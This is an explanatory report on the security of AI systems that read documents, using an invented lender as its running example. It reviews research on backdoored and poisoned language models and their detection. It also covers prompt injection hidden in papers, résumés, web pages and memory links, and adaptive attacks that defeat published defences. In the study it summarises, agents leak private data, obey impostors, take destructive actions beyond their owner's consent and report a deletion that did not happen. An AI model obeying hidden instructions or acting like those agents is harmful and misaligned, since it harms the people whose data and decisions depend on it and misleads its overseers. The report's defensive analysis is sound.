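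The theorem proves that a dishonest trainer could plant such a backdoor, but it is no evidence that any supplier has done so. It also relies on cryptographic assumptions that are widely trusted but unproven. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the inspection-proof version is limited to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Later work extends undetectable backdoors to language models, but relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that is still impractical.

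Two later papers address these limits. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a trainer can hide backdoors from anyone inspecting the weights of a large class of deep feedforward networks. These backdoors have a different effect, letting their owner find very different inputs to which the network gives unusually similar outputs. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) implements the 2022 construction with ordinary scientific software and reports statistical tests that found no difference between clean and backdoored models. Both results concern simpler networks than the language model that reads the lender's payslips.

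Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an outsider who can only poison data is in a weaker position. Suppose the attacker can influence the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, which are the answers attached to them. If training can install a hidden rule from those examples, the rule can't be too hard to learn. A defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's models applied it to new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule was very hard to learn, both sides stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

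The examples are hard for the defender to get. They usually come from red-teaming or from an investigation after an attack, so the result is more useful to a lender that has already caught a batch of doctored files than to one that suspects nothing.

### Removing and detecting backdoors

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Its example is a program that adds numbers (in modular arithmetic) but gets 15% of inputs wrong. To calculate *x + y*, the user picks a random number *u* and has the program calculate *(x + u) + (y − u)*. The correct answer is the same, but the program now works on random inputs, most of which it adds correctly. The user repeats this with different values of *u* and takes the most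 common answer.

This works only if the true relationship between inputs and answers has enough structure to allow such detours. The proofs cover cases where the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain others such as shallow decision trees. A credit score that adds up points for income and debt might qualify. A lender can't simply apply the method to a language model that reads documents, because nobody knows how to add a random amount to text such as an employer's letter and then subtract it.

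Attackers may use ordinary backdoors that don't rely on cryptography, and detectors for these have improved. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner tries to reconstruct a trigger without knowing in advance what it is or what it makes the model do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is a strong result, but with only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the scanner doesn't examine a system's external memory or the software around the model.

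Other methods find clues to the trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model that repeats a hostile phrase whenever a prompt begins with a particular deployment marker. The method found related strings, such as "deploy", and although none of them set off the backdoor, an investigator would still know where to look. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that a trigger caused to continue English text in French or German. Internal features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the response.

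Most of these methods require access to the model's weights or internal activity, which a lender that rents its model doesn't have. The lender can still compare the model's answers with a safe baseline. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) claims 92.5% accuracy and no false positives for a detector of this kind, but the figures come from the detector's own developers. Because the supplier keeps the model's internals secret, the lender has to take the supplier's word for anything more thorough, even though the lender would suffer from a backdoor.

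### Does disclosure help attackers?

The usual argument for secrecy is that people who know the criteria can technically satisfy them without deserving the result. Tax audits and airport screening are the standard examples. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) mentions a more ordinary one, New York City's school admissions lottery. Officials there defend secrecy partly by arguing that parents would game the process.

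Opponents cite Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Employees leave and documents leak, so an organisation can't keep a design secret forever, and replacing a leaked design may be expensive. Kaneko applies the principle by assuming that everyone knows the training procedure and only the backdoor's hidden rule is secret.

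Secrecy also keeps more from honest applicants than from dishonest ones. A fraud ring can compare the results of many applications, whereas an honest applicant applies once and learns very little from a refusal. People can also pool what they learn. Cofone and Strandburg cite research on Uber drivers who used online communities to game the company's algorithm, while Uber kept updating it to close the loopholes it found.

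Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't settle the dispute, however, because a credit decision has no obvious key. A bank can publish its encryption method because the security depends on a secret number, which it can quickly replace. If the lender reveals that certain phrases in an employer's letter improve an applicant's chances, it has no such number to protect it. The nearest equivalent to a key is evidence that an applicant can't easily fake, such as a salary that the lender confirms with the employer. A lender that relies more on such evidence can safely disclose more about how it makes decisions.

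Cofone and Strandburg reach a similar view by asking when disclosure would seriously increase gaming. They argue that four conditions must all hold:

1. The criterion is an imperfect stand-in for what the decision-maker really wants to know.
2. The disclosure concerns something that people can change to improve their chances.
3. The change is worth its cost to them.
4. The change makes them look more eligible without making them more eligible.

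The phrases in the employer's letter meet all four conditions. Paying off a credit card fails the last one, since an applicant who does so is usually a better risk. A past default fails the second because the applicant can't undo it. The lender could also publish the system's objectives and error rates, which give an applicant nothing to change.

These conditions fit individual applicants better than organised attackers. A ring with stolen identities can in effect choose an applicant's age or credit history, which a real person can't. It can also spread the effort of finding a weakness over many applications. Cofone and Strandburg count a description of the training data among the disclosures that ordinarily carry little risk of gaming, but even that might help someone poison the next version. For lending, it makes sense to give such details to an auditor but not to every applicant. This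 is consistent with Cofone and Strandburg's broader proposal to give different audiences different information.

### Who decides how opaque a system is?

Cofone and Strandburg also question the motives of organisations that ask for secrecy. They treat organisations that make consequential decisions as agents of the public, to varying degrees. This creates a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another but has its own interests and knows things that the other doesn't. An organisation may be sincere when it warns that disclosure would let people game its system, but it may also be hiding a biased or careless system. Claims to trade secrecy raise the same doubt, and Cofone and Strandburg find them especially weak when a public body has already paid for the system's development. They therefore don't want decision-makers to judge their own claims to secrecy.

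Their remedy starts with error rates. If a system makes many more mistakes about some groups than others, or if its mistakes are mostly of one kind, the decision-maker would have to justify the pattern or disclose more. A lender may well make more wrongful refusals than wrongful approvals, as Anderson's argument about incentives would imply. Error rates are less useful for finding a small attack. Fifty fraudulent approvals would be only 0.5% of the hypothetical 10,000 monthly applications, and the lender might not count them as mistakes until the borrowers stopped paying.

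Cofone and Strandburg's most important claim for security is that decision-makers control how technically opaque a system is through their choice of algorithm. They add that explainable models often perform almost as well as opaque ones, and they include large language models in their framework. The argument is convincing for a system that scores loan applicants on a dozen figures, because the lender could use a table of points that any officer can read and might lose little accuracy.

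The claim is weaker for a system that reads letters and payslips. A points table can't interpret free text, and no supplier offers an equally capable language model whose reasoning people can follow from start to finish. Cofone and Strandburg point to 2024 work by Anthropic and OpenAI on interpreting language models, and note that an organisation can disclose useful information about even an inscrutable system. But the experiments in *LLM Forensics* show how hard interpretation still is, even when researchers are tracing one simple behaviour, with a trigger they already know, in fairly small models. A lender investigating a suspicious approval wouldn't know whether there was a trigger.

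The lender can still decide how much depends on the language model. It could use the model only to extract the salary and the employer's name, then base the recommendation on a readable scorecard. A hidden instruction might still make the model report the wrong salary, but an officer could check it against the payslip. The lender could also choose a model with downloadable weights and scan it for backdoors. But attackers could then practise on their own copy, and a clean scan would not prove that the model was safe.

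So the claim holds for secrecy and for the design of the whole system, but much less for the mismatch inside a language model. The supplier decides whether to release the weights and describe the training data, while the lender decides what the model reads and how much its output counts. A regulator that placed the whole duty of disclosure on the lender would be demanding information the lender may never have had.

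## How can outsiders steer a decision without breaking in?

Outsiders can steer a decision by writing something that an AI system will read. Job applicants hide keywords in their CVs, researchers have hidden requests for praise in their papers, and companies have tried to plant recommendations for themselves in the memories of AI assistants. There is good evidence that people attempt this, but much less evidence of how often it changes a decision. Researchers who count real attempts usually can't see whether they succeeded, and those who measure the effect mostly use invented documents.

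### Why a model can't separate instructions from data

Programmers largely ended database injection by sending the command and the user's text separately. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why language models have no equivalent fix. David C had noticed that many experienced web developers assumed prompt injection was like database injection.

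A database engine handles commands and values differently, but a language model processes all text in the same way to predict the next token. The lender's credit policy and an applicant's payslip both shape the prediction, and nothing in the calculation requires the policy to override the payslip. So training the model to favour the policy can't guarantee that it will.

David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that misuses its special permissions on behalf of someone who has none. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. An organisation can make attacks less likely to succeed and limit the harm, which depends heavily on what the system has permission to do. If the organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language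 model may be the wrong tool.

Prompt injection also takes less skill than attacking a database, because the attacker can write instructions in ordinary language and doesn't need to know a command language.

### Hidden messages in papers under review

In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers on the preprint server arXiv, using white or microscopic text. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 such papers in a search of the server that month. Most of the messages asked for a positive review or a recommendation to accept. Three dictated the whole review, including which trivial weaknesses to mention. Similar searches of four other preprint servers found none. Lin treats the count as a lower bound, since authors may have removed the text before posting their papers publicly.

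Nobody has shown that any of the 18 papers got a better review. Lin cites an earlier experiment in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in Lin's own trial, hidden prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism. An attacker's success may therefore depend on how the reviewer words the request, which the attacker can't control.

The best evidence from real use comes from conference organisers who used the technique themselves. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid instructions in every paper submitted in 2026, telling any language model that read the paper to include two particular phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The organisers drew each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, so a reviewer had less than a one in ten billion chance of being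 assigned any given pair. They then looked for the phrases in reviews by people who had agreed not to use language models.

They found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. A person checked each review. The conference rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule.

This shows that hidden text in a document can pass through a model into the work of a human expert who is supposed to be exercising judgement. But the phrases were harmless, and making a model use an odd phrase is probably easier than reversing its verdict. We also cannot calculate a success rate from the 795 reviews, because nobody knows how many reviewers used a model and escaped detection. The trick was public knowledge for almost all of the review period, so the organisers probably caught only the most careless reviewers.

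### Hidden text in job applications

The largest count of real attempts comes from job applications. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. Its main detector looks for text that software can extract but a human reader can't see, such as white letters on a white page. A language model then classifies the text as attempted manipulation or a formatting accident. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

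Zhang and colleagues call this rate a conservative lower bound, but their checks don't establish that. They estimate that 14% of the detector's flags are false alarms, which would reduce the rate to about 0.9%. To look for missed cases, they inspected 100 résumés that two detectors had cleared and found no hidden text, but a sample that small is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%. So 1% is a reasonable estimate, though the true rate could be somewhat lower or much higher.

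More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instructions. Instead, applicants had hidden lists of skills, made-up experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. By the paper's percentages, about 140 résumés contained a hidden instruction, or roughly 7 in every 10,000. Zhang and colleagues suggest that keywords may work better because many systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, and an instruction may be lost in that step. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before language models were common in recruitment.

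Recruiters are receiving more manipulated résumés, even though each applicant has recently become less likely to send one. In the dataset covering the longest period, the share of résumés that were manipulated stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, Duke University's account of the study, reports that the number of manipulated résumés rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. The share in the relevant dataset fell from about 1.5% to 1.0% over that time, so the rise must come from the platform handling many more résumés.

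Other estimates vary widely. The staffing company ManpowerGroup told The Independent that it detected hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scans with a new AI system, and that the overall share was probably in the single digits. The hiring platform Greenhouse found white text in 1% of the résumés it processed in the first half of 2025, according to Entrepreneur. In a Greenhouse survey covered by Fortune (2025), 41% of US job seekers admitted to using hidden text or prompt injections. The résumé counts deserve more weight because some survey respondents may have understood the question loosely.

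Recruiters can also find hidden instructions by chance. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) describes a British recruiter who found an instruction to ChatGPT in an engineer's application only because he had turned all the text black.

Zhang and colleagues could not tell from these counts whether hidden text gets anyone an interview, because they had no records of hiring decisions and deliberately avoided testing live systems. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with invented résumés instead. The researchers asked two models to rank ten candidates for an IT support job, then added one sentence to a résumé and asked again. The sentence either praised the candidate or ordered the model to rank the candidate above everyone else.

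When all ten candidates were equally qualified, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved the altered résumé up about four places on average, whichever sentence it contained. Ten equal candidates have an average rank of 5.5, so this put the résumé close to the top. GPT-4o-mini moved it up only 0.6 places for praise but 2.4 for an order. When half the candidates had five years of experience and half had ten, an order moved a less experienced candidate up 6.5 places on DeepSeek-V3.2.

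The advantage shrank as more candidates used the trick and almost vanished once about 80% did, since they couldn't all be ranked first. If real applicants use it as rarely as Zhang and colleagues found, they are in the range where it works best. But the experiment used one job description and measured the models' rankings, not employers' decisions. Neither model is among the strongest available in late 2026.

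### Web pages and assistants' memories

An attacker who can't send a document to an AI system may be able to leave one where the system will find it. Lin recounts that in March 2023 the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information. Later researchers have tried to find out how often people do this outside demonstrations.

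Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known prompt injection patterns. Many of the matches were articles about prompt injection, so the company used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false alarms. SecurityWeek describes the rest as a mixture of pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, helpful guidance, search engine optimisation and some malicious attacks. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. It is hard to judge how serious that rise is without the underlying count, and the scan left out social media. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) also found text of this kind on the web. Neither investigation establishes how often such text changes what chatbots tell ordinary users.

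Commercial attempts to influence assistants are better documented. On 10 February 2026 Microsoft reported finding 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in links that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. The companies were all legitimate businesses, in more than a dozen industries including health and finance. A typical link sat behind a button offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking it opened the person's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asked for the summary, but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

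An assistant that saves such a note may favour the company weeks later, in a conversation about something else. The user would have little reason to connect the advice with the link they clicked. Free software for making the links helps explain how the practice spread to so many industries.

Microsoft documented attempts, but says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. In several cases it could no longer reproduce reported behaviour in its own assistant, Copilot. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who signs a large contract on biased advice, are hypothetical. Microsoft also sells an assistant and the security software it recommends for finding these links. Still, the 31 companies that used the method presumably expected it to bring in customers.

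The same approach could work against the lender if its AI system looked up employers on the web. An applicant could invent an employer, build it a convincing website and wait for the system to read it. The page wouldn't need hidden instructions, because the false information would be enough to mislead the system.

### The mathematics of gaming a score

A person can also influence a decision by changing the facts that the system scores. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) model this as a game in which an organisation publishes a decision rule and people respond to it. In their opening example, a school learns that children from homes with many books tend to do well. If it selects pupils on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody will read.

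In the model, a person has features *x*, such as income and debts, and the rule *f* turns features into a decision. The person can present different features *x′*, at a cost *c(x, x′)*, and chooses the *x′* that maximises

*f(x′) − c(x, x′)*

which is the value of the decision minus the cost of the change. Hardt and colleagues give approval a value of +1 and refusal a value of −1, so winning approval is worth 2. A person who would otherwise be refused makes the cheapest change that wins approval, provided that it costs less than 2. If it costs exactly 2, the model assumes that the person does nothing.

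In an invented example, the lender approves applications that score at least 600 points, approval is worth 1,000 to an applicant, and each point costs 20 to fake. An applicant with 570 points can spend 600 to fake the missing 30 and end up 400 better off. An applicant with 550 points would have to spend 1,000, which would only break even, and so doesn't fake them. Everyone between 551 and 599 will fake the difference, so the lender in effect approves anyone with at least 551 points.

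The lender might respond by raising the minimum score to 650. The table shows what happens to applicants who report their true scores and to those who fake points whenever they would benefit.

| True score | Bar at 600, honest | Bar at 600, fakes if it pays | Bar at 650, honest | Bar at 650, fakes if it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550 or less | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| 551 to 599 | Refused | Approved | Refused | Refused |
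| 600 | Approved | Approved | Refused | Refused |
| 601 to 649 | Approved | Approved | Refused | Approved |
| 650 or more | Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved |

The higher bar shuts out every honest applicant with a true score between 600 and 649, although the lender considers them good risks. Applicants with the same true scores who fake points still get their loans. If everyone faked points whenever it was worthwhile, the bar would work almost perfectly, and the lender's only mistake would be to refuse someone with exactly 600.

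The result is worse if some people can cheat more cheaply than others. A fraud ring that reuses its forged documents might pay only 10 per point, so faking up to 99 points would be worthwhile. At a bar of 650, the lender would then approve a ring member with a true score of 551 and refuse an honest applicant with 649.

How well an organisation can do depends on the cost function. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods that come close to the best possible accuracy for "separable" costs, which have the form *c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}*. The loan example fits this form because the cost is 20 times the new score minus 20 times the old one. They also proved that, for general cost functions, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works in every case.

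*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reports an experiment based on Hardt and colleagues' setting, in which a classifier was right 81% of the time when nobody adapted. Once people could adapt, its accuracy fell to about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. A second classifier, trained to anticipate the changes, recovered to about 80%. However, people in the experiment adapted according to a formula that the second classifier correctly assumed. A real lender would have to guess how much money or effort cheating takes. Overall accuracy also doesn't show how many of the remaining errors affect honest people.

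### Where gaming ends and attack begins

Hardt and colleagues reserve the word "gaming" for methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules". Buying books without reading them is gaming in this sense, whereas forging a payslip is fraud, but their mathematical model represents both only as costs. It can therefore predict who will change their features but not who has done something wrong.

To distinguish persuasion, gaming and attacks, it helps to ask whether the content is true and whether the people responsible for the decision can see it. An applicant who describes a real job in flattering terms, in ordinary type, is trying to persuade. An applicant who chooses certain true phrases because they impress the model is gaming the system. This exploits a quirk but leaves the officer reviewing the application free to disagree. A hidden instruction is an attack because it makes the machine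 read something the officer can't.

Listing real skills in white text is a harder case. The applicant hasn't lied, and may see the trick as a fair response to a crude keyword filter. But hiding the text prevents a recruiter from checking the claim, so it is closer to an attack than to persuasion. The applicant's intention affects how much they are to blame, but it matters less when defending against hidden text. Tianlong Chen, one of the résumé researchers, told Kingery that some applicants may have used templates without knowing that they contained hidden text.

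The ICML organisers also hid text, but they ran the review process and used the text to enforce a rule that the reviewers had accepted. The practice is still controversial. The Transmitter (2026) quotes one critic who calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that won't solve the larger problems of peer review, while Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, defends them as "viable and feasible".

Some researchers behind the 18 papers offered a similar defence, claiming that their hidden text was a trap for reviewers who broke the rules. Lin rejects this because a trap could have used any instruction, such as one to review a different paper, but these messages were consistently requests for praise.

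### Is it a computer crime?

Laws against hacking usually depend on authorisation, and someone who submits a document through the proper channel has permission to submit it. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), Ryan Calo, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues found it unclear whether the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, covers someone who fools a machine-learning system without breaking into it. A broad reading could criminalise people who wear make-up to confuse a face-recognition camera, and could frighten off security researchers, while a narrow one would leave some harmful attacks outside the Act.

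The US Supreme Court has since narrowed part of the Act. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database for money. The court held that people exceed their authorised access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they are allowed to obtain. On this reading, an applicant who submits a payslip containing a hidden instruction through the upload page has not exceeded authorised access.

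Another part of the Act may still apply. It covers anyone who knowingly sends information or a command to a computer and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorisation. "Damage" includes any impairment to the integrity of data or a system. A prosecutor could argue that the hidden instruction impaired the integrity of the recommendation. The defence could reply that the model was undamaged and processed the text as its developers had built it to.

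English law probably covers the hidden instruction more easily. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to do an unauthorised act intended to impair the operation of a program or the reliability of data, even without unauthorised access. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent about five million emails to a former employer. The High Court held that the owner of a mail server consents to receiving ordinary email, but not email sent to disrupt the system. By analogy, a lender consents to receiving payslips, but not to receiving commands to its model.

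Fraud law fits most loan applications better than computer-misuse law does. England's Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements submitted to a machine, even if no human is involved. US federal law makes it a crime to lie to a federally insured bank to influence a loan. Both would cover an invented salary, whether or not the applicant hid it. A bare instruction to approve the loan is harder to prosecute as a lie because a command is neither true nor false, but a court might find the whole document deceptive.

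Including true phrases in an employer's letter is unlikely to break any of these laws. The links that Microsoft found may not break them either, since the user clicks the button and the user's own account sends the request. A regulator might do better to treat the links as deceptive marketing. Legislators wrote all of these laws long before today's language models, so much will depend on how courts interpret the wording.

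### How well do defences hold?

Most defences against prompt injection do well against attacks their designers already know about. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who adapt. Some of these defences target prompt injection, and others try to stop users from getting forbidden answers from a model. The researchers used automated methods that repeatedly propose attacks, score the results and keep the best attempts. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

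They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the designers of most had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The table gives results for some of the prompt injection defences.

| Approach | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
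| Train the model on examples of attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Screen text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Screen text with a separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Run the model again with a different task and compare its actions | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

On a standard set of fixed attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. A supplier could honestly quote such figures to the lender and still give a poor idea of how its product would perform against a determined fraudster. People were also better attackers than the software. On a selected set of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors, taken together, succeeded every time.

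These experiments deliberately gave the attacker ample computing power and, in the attacks on detectors, the detector's confidence score after every attempt. A loan applicant sees only a decision and a few reasons. But a fraud ring that found out which model and detector the lender used could rent the same ones and practise in private.

Ordinary attackers seem far less sophisticated. Zhang and colleagues found no résumés with the machine-optimised text used in much academic research, and every hidden instruction they found was in readable language. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks, though they fail against strong ones.

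The detector also has to suit the documents. Zhang and colleagues tried three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. PromptArmor caught seven and PromptGuard caught five. DataSentinel caught 87, but only 0.9% of its alarms were correct, which means it flagged more than 9,000 résumés. Hidden keywords look like any other text in a résumé, so a detector that reads only the words has little evidence that they were hidden. The researchers chose the 100 résumés from those that both of their own detectors had flagged, so the test can't show how much better their detectors are.

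Comparing what a person sees with what the software extracts is still a sensible defence against hidden text. Zhang and colleagues' cheaper detector costs about $0.0001 per résumé. At that price, the lender could screen all 10,000 of its monthly applications for about a dollar. If an instruction in plain black type got through, the officer could at least see it.

Evidence from 2026 gives little reason to think newer models have solved the problem. When the ICML organisers tested leading models shortly before their submission deadline, most followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. The instructions were harmless, so models might resist malicious ones more often. Gavish (2026) wrote in April, in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one can "solve" and then leave behind.

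The lender can also make cheating more expensive instead of trying to recognise it. If it phones employers to confirm every salary, a forged payslip works only if someone also poses as the employer. Suppose this raises the cost of faking a point from 20 to 100. Cheating is then worthwhile only for applicants who are fewer than 10 points short, so the lender can leave the bar near 600 and keep lending to honest people just above it. A reworded instruction wouldn't get around the check, as long as the lender calculates the score from the confirmed salary and not from the model's reading of the payslip.

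## How do deployment choices change what an attack can do?

The same instruction hidden in a payslip can do no damage at one lender and cost another a great deal of money, even if both rent the same model. The damage depends on how much each lender lets the system read and do, whose account it uses, and whether anyone checks its output before acting on it. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, recommends assuming that the model inside an AI agent is entirely malicious, in which case the damage it could do would depend mainly on the capabilities its deployer had given it.

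### One payslip at four lenders

Suppose four lenders use the same model, and a hidden instruction fools it one time in five. A fraud ring sends each lender fifty doctored payslips and asks for a loan of 5,000 every time. The model therefore gives the ring the answer it wants ten times at each lender. (The lenders and all these numbers are invented.)

| Lender | What the system does | What the ring gets |
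|---|---|---|
| A | Reads the salary from the payslip, which an officer confirms with the employer before deciding | Nothing, unless someone also poses as the employer |
| B | Recommends a decision to an officer | One loan, if the officers catch nine of the ten |
| C | Approves loans of up to 5,000 by itself | Ten loans, worth 50,000 |
| D | Approves loans by itself, and can also search applicants' files and send email | Ten loans, and possibly other people's bank statements |

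A test of the model alone would give all four lenders the same figure, a 20% success rate for the attacker.

Lender D's losses also depend on whose account the system uses. If the system has its own account, with access only to the application it is working on, the ring gets no more than it would from Lender C. If it uses an officer's account, it can open every file the officer can, perhaps all 10,000 from that month. The log would then record the system's actions under the officer's name.

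Meta's "Rule of Two", published in 2025, is a rule of thumb for such choices. Unless a person supervises it, an agent should have at most two of the following: exposure to untrusted content, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the power to change things or communicate with the outside world. Lender D's system has all three. Lender C's arguably has only two, since it opens only the applicant's own file, but the lender still loses 50,000. The rule seems better at preventing theft than at preventing bad decisions.

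### Two weeks with six agents

In early 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested six agents with even broader permissions than Lender D's, as described in *Agents of Chaos*. The agents used OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging, files and a lasting memory. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents worked on isolated virtual machines, but they could use email and the chat service Discord, run commands without restriction and rewrite their own operating instructions. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers looked for ways to make the agents fail.

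Several agents disclosed information they could read. One refused to reveal a Social Security number in its owner's email, then disclosed it when the same person asked for the full message. (The researchers had made up the personal details.) Another gave someone other than its owner a list of 124 emails, and later the text of nine of them.

The agents also had trouble telling who was entitled to give them orders. One agent recognised from a mismatched account that someone claiming to be its owner was an impostor. But when the impostor started a new private conversation, the agent had no record of the earlier one and accepted the claim. It then deleted its own memory files and let the impostor reassign administrative access.

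Withholding one tool was no protection if the agent had a more powerful one. A researcher asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, but it could run commands, so it wiped its local email setup. It had checked this twice with the researcher, who was not its owner, but never asked the owner. It reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still on the mail provider's server.

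One agent adopted a shared rulebook that an outsider could edit afterwards. It followed the outsider's new rules by trying to shut down other agents and removing people from the chat server. It also passed the rulebook to another agent without being asked.

The agents resisted other attempts. They refused to spread disguised instructions, to forge the sender of an email and to alter stored messages directly, even though one agent had the technical means to do so. Two agents rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said that a thief had taken over the owner's accounts. But they checked the story by asking the Discord account the thief supposedly controlled. If the story had been true, the thief could have reassured them.

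The two Claude agents had the same model and the same owner, but when a researcher asked each of them to move a file, one complied and the other refused. The agent that refused then warned the first that the request looked like manipulation. A deployer who tested the request only once, on the agent that refused, would have gained false confidence.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist and didn't try to estimate how often they happen. They didn't record every failed attempt, and several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The software was also at an early stage, and few companies would knowingly give an agent so much freedom. The study is good evidence of what broad permissions make possible, but a lender can't use it to estimate how often its own system would fail.

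### Are social approaches the more immediate threat?

Shapira and colleagues suggest that low-effort social approaches may endanger deployed agents sooner than the technical jailbreaks that most research focuses on. Jailbreaks are inputs that get a model to break its own rules, and researchers often use automated searches to look for them. The participants in *Agents of Chaos* mostly relied on ordinary conversation, in which they claimed authority, invented deadlines or complained. One researcher reproached an agent for a real breach of privacy and rejected each remedy it offered, until the agent had deleted names from its memory and agreed to leave the server. The agent's owner reversed the agreement to leave with a single message.

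Other studies give the claim some support. Human competitors outperformed automated search in Nasr and colleagues' experiments, and the résumés that Zhang and colleagues examined contained readable language and no machine-optimised text. People who want a job or a loan seem to try the methods that take the least effort first.

But *Agents of Chaos* doesn't compare the two kinds of attack. The researchers chose to focus on failures arising from tools, memory and conversations with several people, and did not run automated jailbreaks against the same agents. The more technical-looking attempts, such as encoded text and fake administrator commands, failed in more than 14 variations. But one person wrote most of them by hand, so their failure is weak evidence of how a well-equipped attacker would fare. The categories also overlap, since the editable rulebook was a form of indirect prompt injection,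 which many security specialists would call a technical attack.

A fair comparison would give both kinds of attacker the same agents, permissions and time, and measure the harm each caused. Until someone does this, the claim is plausible for agents that anyone can message, but weaker for the lender, whose applicants can only upload documents and can't argue with the system. The claim would be stronger for the lender if it added a chat assistant with access to applications.

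### When use outgrows the tests

A deployer can widen an attacker's opportunities without meaning to. Suppose the lender first tests its system on salaried applicants who want small loans, with an officer reading every file. A year later, the system also handles self-employed applicants, the loan limit has doubled, and officers open only the files the system marks as doubtful. Each change may have been sensible, but together they mean the lender is now using a system that the original test didn't cover.

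Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026), in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, reviewed 60 studies of technical debt, the problems that shortcuts and poor choices in building or running a system cause later. They identify 31 types in AI and link them to 12 security vulnerabilities and 6 safety hazards. In their account, changing data, repeated model updates and feedback loops gradually make a system more "porous", so that failures and attacks spread more easily. One type of debt is the "undeclared consumer", someone who uses a system's output without its developers knowing. At the lender, a marketing team might start offering credit cards to everyone the system recommends, so an applicant who fooled the system with a doctored payslip would get a card as well as a loan.

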